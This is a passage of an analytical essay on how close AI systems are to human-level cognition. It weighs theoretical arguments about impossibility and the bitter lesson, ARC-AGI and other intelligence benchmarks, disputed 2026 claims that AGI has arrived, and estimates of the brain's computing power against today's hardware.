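Other evidence is similarly mixed. Lake and Baroni's network learned an unfamiliar language from a few examples but failed when a task required longer outputs than it had practised. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* (2026) reports that current systems are still unstable on tests of cause and effect, and suggests that larger models may not fix this. If "seamlessly" means without failures like these, the prediction still stands, but people would also fall short of that standard, since many students who can solve an equation in a mathematics lesson do not recognise the same equation in physics.

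Vincent Carchidi used this argument in Military Strategy Magazine to question the unspoken assumption behind long-term military plans. In 2023 General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, predicted that about a third of advanced armed forces would be robotic within 10 to 15 years. Japan planned to give up its attack and observation helicopters as it adopted uncrewed systems, which would let it manage with 1,000 fewer people. Carchidi warns that if Bishop is right, such machines will improve but will always be prone to stupid and possibly catastrophic mistakes. He cites an American system for detecting human movement, which Marines got past by turning somersaults or hiding under cardboard boxes.

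Carchidi is agnostic about whether the argument succeeds, and he allows that reproducing intelligence may be possible but extraordinarily difficult. Still, he considers it an evasion for planners to put their hopes in clever engineering instead of intelligence. This seems too harsh, because a drone that replaces a helicopter has to find its target and leave everyone else alone, and its error rate would be the same whether or not it understood what a target was. His examples are a good reason to doubt that the error rate will fall far enough, but planners can find out by testing the machines against people who are trying to fool them.

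### The bitter lesson

Even if computation can supply the abilities, builders may still need a theory of cognition to know what to compute. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued from 70 years of AI research that they usually do better without building one in. Researchers like to put their own knowledge into a program. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and a general method that can use more computing power eventually overtakes the program. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because the winning method is seldom the one researchers favored.

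Chess is his clearest case. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on searching enormous numbers of possible continuations. Many researchers who had spent years trying to program human understanding of the game complained that Deep Blue did not play the way people do. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, though the winning programs also learned to estimate which side a position favoured by playing against themselves.

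In speech recognition, the contest began in the 1970s, when the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of hidden states and estimate from data how likely each state is to produce each sound. These models needed much more computation and less knowledge of speech, and according to Sutton they won. Deep learning later used even more computation and relied even less on knowledge of speech.

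These cases do not show that builders can do without ideas. Sutton wants them to build in methods of discovery, meaning search and learning, rather than what people have already discovered about chess or space, but somebody had to invent those methods. Deep Blue's team also consulted grandmasters about its opening moves and how it scored positions. Even the vision networks he praises use convolution, which builds in the assumption that the same features are worth looking for in every part of a picture.

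The tasks were also easy to score. A game has a winner, and a transcript either matches what the speaker said or does not, so a program's attempts can be scored millions of times. Nobody has a comparable score for cognition as a whole. The scaling laws that now guide the training of language models describe how well the models predict text, which is not the same as measuring their overall cognition.

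The physicist Giorgio Parisi puts more weight on theory. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* quotes a February 2026 interview in which he said what it would take to truly understand AI: "We need to understand the brain." He may be right, but his remark is about explaining a system, and engineers have often built things they could not fully explain.

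### What the theory of flight contributed

Aeroplanes are the usual example of building something before fully understanding it. They fly without feathers or flapping. The Wright brothers made their first powered flights in December 1903, before anyone had a full theory of how a wing works. Ludwig Prandtl published his account of the thin layer of air next to a surface in 1904, and his theory of wings of finite length in 1918.

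But the Wrights did not work by blind trial and error. About a century earlier, George Cayley had separated the problem of lifting an aircraft from the problem of driving it forward, and engineers had since used a formula for lift:

lift = k × wing area × speed² × a coefficient for the wing's shape and angle

The brothers' 1901 glider produced much less lift than the formula predicted. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and measured the performance of up to 200 small wings. They also worked out that the value of k should be about 0.0033, not the accepted 0.005. With everything else unchanged, a wing predicted to lift 300 pounds would lift only 198. Later theory helped designers improve on the first aircraft. Prandtl's work, for example, allowed them to calculate how a wing's shape affects its drag.

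The Wrights flew before there was a complete theory of flight, but they had a partial theory and a way to measure partial success. In Marr's terms, they knew what problem a wing has to solve. AI builders can measure progress at predicting the next word, much as the Wrights could test wings in a wind tunnel. But for cognition as a whole they have a list of faculties and several rival definitions, so the comparison with flight is less encouraging than it first seems.

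### A claimed proof of impossibility

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, most of them cognitive scientists, went further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They granted that cognition is computation but claimed to prove mathematically that creating it by learning from data is intractable, and so cannot work in practice.

A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the size of the input. When n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰. The proof is meant to show that learning human-like behaviour is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also provide fast methods for a huge family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

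The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behaviour and may use any learning method, present or future. Each item of data pairs a situation, written as a string of up to n bits, with something a person might do in it. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, whose behaviour in a random situation s satisfies:

probability that A does something human-like ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

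Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours and |Bₛ| is the number that people might show in situation s. If people might do any of 10 things out of a possible 1,000, random choice would succeed 1 per cent of the time, and the program has to beat that by only the small margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, though no faster than 1 divided by a fixed power of n. The learning method needs only a small probability of finding such a program, and the same limit applies to how fast that probability may shrink.

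van Rooij and colleagues connect this with an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives samples, each consisting of n bits and a label of 0 or 1, with a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program can predict every label, or no short program can do appreciably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to say which. It sounds easy, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable.

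Suppose a fast learning method M could do Dr Ingenia's job. We could give M the Perfect-vs-Chance samples, with the bits as situations and the labels as behaviours, test the program it produces on new samples, and repeat this several times. A perfect predictor exists if the best program beats chance, and doesn't exist otherwise. M would therefore give us a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. No fast solution is possible, so M cannot exist.

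van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". If it seems human-like, the tests were too easy. They add that building cognition piece by piece would not help, because if engineers could tractably make the pieces and put them together, they would have solved the intractable problem after all.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof at the point where M receives the new samples. M was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the Perfect-vs-Chance samples can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including sources that don't resemble human behaviour. A method that learned human behaviour well might fail on these samples, and its failure would not show whether a predictor exists. The proof works only if M can learn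 from every such source, which is a far harder task than Dr Ingenia's. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no fast method can learn everything.

Human behaviour is much more orderly than that. A person's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same proof would then show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012. It would also show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

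Every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Convolution, for example, is a bias that suits photographs. Guerzhoy considers inductive bias an obstacle to repairing the proof, though it is not where the proof fails. A successful proof would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and then rule out every learner whose bias happened to suit it. One might try to avoid this requirement by arguing that people can carry out any procedure, including unlearnable ones. Guerzhoy replies that people have little working memory and do long calculations on paper. If the data include their written steps, learning may become much easier.

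A problem can be intractable in general and still have many easy cases. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, a 2020 paper that van Rooij co-wrote, describes choosing a rational action as a problem with intractable special cases, although people act sensibly much of the time. Nobody has shown that learning human behaviour is one of the hard cases, which would be necessary to show that it is intractable.

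Nor has anyone shown that it is one of the easy ones, as Guerzhoy admits. But van Rooij and colleagues' more modest point still holds, that something can be possible in principle and out of reach in practice, so nobody is entitled to call AGI inevitable. The claim that AGI requires an advance in the theory of cognition is similarly unproven. Builders have repeatedly succeeded without a full theory when they could measure their progress, but no one has yet built cognition as a whole this way.

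## How far are the systems of 2026 from human-level cognition?

Researchers have no agreed measure of cognition as a whole, so they have tried to derive one from mathematics and to borrow one from psychology. On the resulting tests, the best systems of 2026 learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, but a leading model of 2025 scored zero for storing new memories.

### Two formulas for intelligence

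Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most general measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action from everything the agent has seen so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate.
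- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Suppose the shortest program for a guessing game is 10 bits long and the shortest for a richer game is 20 bits, though real programs would be longer. The games' weights are then 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576. An agent that plays the guessing game perfectly and scores zero on the richer one loses about 0.1 per cent of the marks available from the two games. Each complicated environment, such as a hospital or a shop, therefore counts for almost nothing, although there are far more complicated environments than simple ones.

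No program can calculate this sum. Finding K(μ) would require checking whether any program shorter than a known one simulates μ, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. The sum also has infinitely many terms, and its value depends on the programming language used to measure length. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a perverse choice of language can push an agent's score close to the top or bottom of the scale. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness found a way to estimate the sum from a random sample of programs, but they used it to compare simple learning programs with one another, not with people.

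François Chollet, then at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by skill. A developer can buy almost any skill with enough training data, or build it in by hand, and neither makes the system better at the next task. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its weights and averages, the core of his formula for a task is:

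difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

If one player masters a new card game in 20 hands and another needs 20 million, both end with the same skill, but the first has shown far more intelligence. Chollet's formula also measures these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly either.

He therefore designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The puzzles need only knowledge that young children have, such as counting and recognising objects, so training on a large amount of text helps a system little. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who took the private version scored 97 and 98 per cent. In a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, up to ten members of the public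 tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. This does not show that a typical person would score 100 per cent.

Machines have caught up on both tests. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 98.5 per cent on the first and 95.8 per cent on the second for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, released in November 2026.

### Ten abilities, one of them missing

Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors took their measure from human psychology. *A Definition of AGI*, whose ten-part score came up earlier, sets the standard at a well-educated adult. Its ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over a century by studying which test scores rise and fall together across people. The results for two OpenAI models, with each ability marked out of 10, were:

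| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

Storage includes retaining the gist of a story, or remembering a user's correction and applying it later without a reminder. GPT-5 scored zero, as GPT-4 had two years before. The total can hide a failure like this. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in the tenth has an average of (9 × 100 + 0) / 10, or 90 per cent, which sounds close to AGI. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0.

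Henry Molaison's case suggests that an average of ten abilities is misleading here. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form almost no new memories of facts or events and needed care for the rest of his life, but he kept an above-average IQ and would still have had a high average score.

But the geometric mean is too sensitive to scores near zero. If the tenth score rose from 0 to 1 per cent, the geometric mean would jump from 0 to 63 per cent, even though nobody would notice the improvement. It would also be 0 for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, although GPT-5 is plainly the better system. Since AGI means matching people across the whole range, the lowest of the ten scores is a more sensible measure than either mean.

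The theory of human cognition may also fit machines badly. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a few tests are a good guide to a person's abilities. GPT-5's results on one kind of task are a much poorer guide to its results on another. It got full marks for mathematics but 4 out of 10 for visual processing.

These scores are also dated, because GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Its 7 for on-the-spot reasoning is probably too low for the best systems of late 2026, which have improved a great deal at two parts of that ability, planning and working out unstated rules from feedback. Better reasoning alone is less likely to have raised the zero for storage, because a model's weights stay fixed while people use it.

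In the framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026, a system and a large sample of adults do the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The result is a profile showing the percentage of people the system beat in each of the ten faculties. If it outscored 870 of 1,000 people at reasoning and 120 at learning, the profile would read 87 and 12. The profile gives no total or average, which would hide the low score for learning. Burnell and colleagues would treat a score below the human median in any faculty as a significant weakness. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but they would still want to examine it further, because no practical test covers everything people can do.

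Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three imaginary systems and explain why a real profile would be hard to produce. Many good tests are public, so the answers may be in a model's training data. The available tests also have large gaps for learning, attention, social cognition and the monitoring of one's own thinking. It is therefore hard to say with any confidence whether a machine is above or below the median person in these four of the ten faculties.

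### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs Chollet's tests, released ARC-AGI-3, a test that bears directly on learning. It is a set of small two-dimensional games, each with several levels, and the player gets no instructions. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to try moves, see what changes on the grid, and work out what the controls do, what the dangers are and what counts as winning. A language model receives each picture of the grid as text.

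The score depends on both how many levels a player finishes and how many actions it needs. The foundation first tested the games on about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If the median is 40, a system that finishes in 40 actions has matched the baseline, and one that takes 400 has learned much less efficiently. Counting actions comes close to Chollet's idea of efficiency, because a player gains experience with each action.

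The foundation says that humans can solve every game, but the average person does much worse than that suggests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, since its own model had just scored 38.3 per cent. Still, the human baseline leaves out everyone who failed to finish a level, so it must somewhat overstate how well people do.

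The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1 per cent when the test came out. Six months later the foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, from the same model run with different harnesses.

During a game, a model can keep what it learns only in its context window. The foundation's Standard harness carries forward the notes a model chooses to write, but not the private reasoning behind them. In July, OpenAI examined how this affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them, the model's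 score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The foundation's second harness, the Provider Adapter, lets developers use features such as retained reasoning and summarisation.

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7, so the like-for-like improvement was from 7.8 to 62.7.

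ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, where the model alone decides what to write down. This is reasonable, since keeping good notes is a skill. But people remember what they were thinking a moment ago as they play, and nobody regards that as outside help, so the higher score seems fairer for comparing models with people. In the harness that produced that score, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

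Astra's notes are also relevant to the old dispute between symbolic and neural-network approaches to AI. Astra is a neural network, and nobody gave it a symbolic language for these games, but it invented a shorthand for each one and used it to plan. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" records a plan for moving two mechanisms.

Newer models have repeated the result. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, an article for a small technology site, gives their scores in the Standard harness, and ARC Prize lists higher ones:

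| Model | Standard harness | Higher score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google, October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 is well ahead in the Standard harness and slightly behind two of the others in the second column, so even the ranking of the leading systems depends on the software around them.

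A high score also does not show that a system is general. The foundation runs competitions in which teams build programs for its tests. Faisal reports that the best entry in 2026 scored 91.25 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner, and that the best on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56 per cent. A model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, though it would be no use for work such as drafting a contract. The argument that Astra is general must therefore rest on the same system's ability to do other things as well, such as writing software and doing advanced mathematics.

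### Has AGI arrived?

OpenAI announced Astra on 3 September. Its *GPT-6 Astra* claimed that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning it leaves no room for improvement, and cited only the 99.9 per cent figure. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that people might look back and say AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with this model. He went further in an interview quoted in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026): "For me personally, I do think we're there." A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived", a belief from which both Nvidia and OpenAI profit.

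The AGI Society, which publishes research on general intelligence, pointed out that neither man had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no generally accepted test exists. ARC Prize called Astra a step change in what models can do but declined to call it AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike starting a business.

Two Australian researchers objected to OpenAI's claim on different grounds in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that no definition of AGI is stable enough for anyone to judge the claim. If a company says its system is smarter than humans, she wants to know which humans, at what, and with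 what tools.

Walsh's challenge is the more useful one for testing a claim about the whole range of cognition, because finding one ordinary ability that Astra lacks would be enough to refute the claim. Lasting memory is the obvious ability to check. Johnson is right that the word is unstable, but one can still fix a definition and test the claim against it. The AGI Society did this by comparing Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests. The list includes Steve Wozniak's test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and ten varied tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The society found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the dimensions researchers have proposed.

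Brockman might expect to do well on the economic definition in OpenAI's charter, but OpenAI's own figures offer limited support. Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks with several steps, and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, which covers longer professional assignments. These figures would be more informative with human scores for comparison, since a professional might not get full marks either. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same overall score as GPT-5.6 Sol, but lower scores for customer support and for reasoning over long documents. So a system can evidently improve enormously at learning new games without improving at everything else.

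Reliability was still a problem in the next version. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test in which models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. It got each of the others wrong at least once, so an employer could not leave it to do the accounts unchecked. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that the model could solve extremely hard problems and still misjudge what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it concerns social cognition, one of the faculties for which Burnell and colleagues found the tests lacking.

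The ARC Prize Foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says it hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027. The new tasks will require original ideas, which brings the series closer to Hassabis's definition of AGI. OpenAI may already have some evidence that AI can produce such ideas. In September it disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. The AGI Society warned against crediting Astra with the discovery, since an AGI has to be a single system that can do all of these things.

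## Does human-level cognition need more or different hardware?

The brain is the only hardware known to support the whole range of human cognition, and it runs on about 20 watts. If no practical computer could match the brain, AGI would have to wait for better hardware, however good the software became. The usual unit for comparing brains with computers is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on two numbers. A computer's speed is the number of FLOPs it can perform per second, written FLOP/s.

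### How fast is the brain?

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which estimates the computing speed that would be enough for any cognitive task a person can do. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that wanted to forecast AI. He compares the work to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough for a bridge, though somebody might build one with fewer.

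He puts most weight on counting events inside the brain, which he calls the mechanistic method. Neurons send each other brief electrical pulses, called spikes, across connections called synapses. The estimate has three steps:

1. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. Each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second on average. Multiplying by the number of synapses gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses every second.
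3. In a simple model, it takes about 1 FLOP to calculate the effect of one arriving spike. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the simple model leaves something out, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The computer would also have to calculate when each neuron fires and how experience changes the synapses. Carlsmith argues that both calculations would plausibly fit within the same range. Diffusing chemicals, electric fields and the brain's other cells may carry signals too, but these are mostly slower, less precise or less common than spikes, so he expects them to add little to the computation needed.

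The functional method starts from a part of the brain that computers can partly imitate and scales up to the whole. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated that 10⁹ calculations per second would do the work of the retina. The whole brain is between 1,000 and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons, energy use or another measure, so it would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵. Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, but it also anticipates where a moving object is going, among other things. Neural networks trained to predict the retina's output need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales up to 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the whole brain.

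Carlsmith tried the same approach with the visual cortex. An image-recognition network needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to classify ten pictures a second. His middle guess is that this task represents 1 per cent of what the visual cortex does, and that fully matching people would take 100 times more computation. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, though he calls the inputs "very made-up".

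The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, a rule of physics that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts can power at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. If every FLOP erased at least one bit, no computer with the brain's power supply could exceed that many FLOP/s. Today's multiplier circuits erase many more bits per FLOP, which lowers the ceiling to about 10¹⁹. But the brain may not compute as a chip does, and in theory a machine can do complicated calculations while erasing very little, so Carlsmith does not treat this as a strict limit.

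The communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. AI Impacts, a research project, estimated the traffic across the brain's connections and concluded that supercomputers with similar traffic do arithmetic at 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought a single $10,000 chip could probably handle the brain's traffic, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

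Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software. He puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 per cent.

The mechanistic range is wide because its uncertainties multiply. The number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of 10, the firing rate by another 10 and the computation needed to model each spike by 100. Together these produce the 10,000-fold range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The computation per spike is the hardest to estimate, because neuroscientists cannot reliably measure how a living neuron turns its inputs into spikes. They also do not know what task most circuits perform, so they cannot tell which details a model could leave out. Researchers have had a wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had a simulation that behaved like the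 worm across a wide range of situations.

Better instruments might not solve this. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and change every signal. The methods revealed interesting patterns but did not explain how the processor handled information.

Because there is so little evidence, experts' estimates depend heavily on their starting assumptions. Some start with simple models and want proof that more detail is necessary, while others start with the full biology and want proof that any of it can be left out. Scaling up one very detailed network model of a single neuron would give an estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith admits that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower numbers.

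### Brains and computers compared

The comparisons that follow are arithmetic, and they are only as good as the estimates that go into them.

The first concerns speed and memory. For the H100, a chip that AI companies have used widely since 2022, NVIDIA lists a peak of almost 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, assuming the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. Without this shortcut, the peak is about 10¹⁵, so a single chip reaches Carlsmith's central estimate. But storing the strength of each of 10¹⁴ synapses in one byte would take 100 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 1,250 chips would be needed. Together, they would be more than 1,000 times as fast as the estimate requires and would draw up to 875 kilowatts, about 44,000 times as much as a brain.

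One byte per synapse could be too much or too little. In 2015, Bartol and colleagues used the sizes of synapses in a rat's hippocampus to estimate that each could store about 4.7 bits, a little over half a byte. But a computer may also have to record which neurons a synapse connects, and identifying one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes 37 bits. Carlsmith describes a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich whose synaptic weights would have filled 10,000 terabytes. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program recomputed the anatomy at every step instead of storing it, which required more arithmetic.

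A thinking machine may not need a number for every synapse. A language model with a trillion one-byte weights fits in the memory of 13 H100s and can hold more facts than any person knows.

The second comparison is about learning. Thirty years is roughly 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s a brain would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 30. Projections by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, imply that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. GPT-4's training therefore took as much arithmetic as 20 thirty-year lives, and Grok 4's as much as 500. The answer changes a great deal with the assumed speed of the brain:

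| Brain's speed (FLOP/s) | H100s needed for speed alone | FLOP in 30 years | GPT-4's training, in 30-year lives | Grok 4's training, in 30-year lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹³ | 0.01 | 10²² | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 10²⁴ | 20 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10²¹ | 1,000,000 | 10³⁰ | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

The training totals are uncertain too, because companies seldom publish them. Epoch AI, for example, labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and bases it partly on a guess about how much larger that model was than its predecessors.

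The third comparison is about energy. A brain that uses 20 watts for 30 years consumes about 5,300 kilowatt-hours. SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has a capacity of 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). At full load, it would use that much energy in 20 seconds.

### Is arithmetic speed what computers lack?

On these figures, computers have had enough arithmetic speed for some time. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is above the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, but nobody knew how to program it to think like a person. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 one data centre could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month. At Carlsmith's central estimate, that is over 400 times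 as much arithmetic each month as a human brain does in thirty years.

The extra computation has not given models the whole range of human ability. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarised a trial of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from the institute's own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. Grok 4 also suggests that size is not enough. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that it learned from more data than any model before it, but did not do markedly better in assessments than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that it lacked other companies' improvements in method. A comparison between companies cannot isolate one cause, but Grok 4 should have stood out if a lack of computation had been the main obstacle.

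One reason to be careful with this inference is that the brain could be much faster than Carlsmith thinks. If it runs at 10²¹ FLOP/s, matching its speed would take a million H100s, and training Grok 4 would have used only as much computation as a human brain does in about five days. But that estimate comes from a single model of a neuron, and it isn't evidence that cognition depends on all the detail in the model.

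Training a system also takes far more computation than running it. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. Today's models learn less from each example than people do, so training them with as much computation as a brain does in a lifetime may not make them as capable as a person.

Evolution has shaped a baby's brain before birth, so it does not start from random weights. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, estimated in 2020 that repeating evolution's search would take around 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is far out of reach. But developers can skip most of that search by designing networks deliberately and training them on text that people have written. The human genome also holds only about 750 megabytes, far too little to specify the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses, so growth and experience must determine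 most of them.

Speed can still matter indirectly. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that laboratories need to experiment with methods before they commit to a long and costly training run. Those experiments use a lot of computation, so a company with too few chips may be slower to find the software it lacks, even if it has enough chips to run that software.

### The limits on today's hardware

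A chip running a language model often spends little of its time on arithmetic, because it has to read every weight involved from memory before the model can produce the next word. An H100 chip reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading the weights of a model with 70 billion one-byte weights takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at two operations per weight, takes about 0.14 milliseconds. With a single user, the chip therefore spends over 99 per cent of its time waiting for data and cannot produce more than 48 words a second, even if its arithmetic were faster.

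Operators reduce the waste by batching, which means calculating the next word for many users each time the chip reads the weights. But each user's conversation has its own stored data, which the chip must also read. Batching also doesn't speed up a single chain of reasoning, because each word depends on the ones before it. Splitting the model across more chips makes the chain faster, but the chips then have to exchange results.

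The venture-capital firm Wing reports in *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* that peak arithmetic speed grew about 60,000-fold over two decades while memory speed grew only about 100-fold, and that the gap widens with every generation of chips. More recent figures from Epoch AI are more encouraging. On its index, which counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

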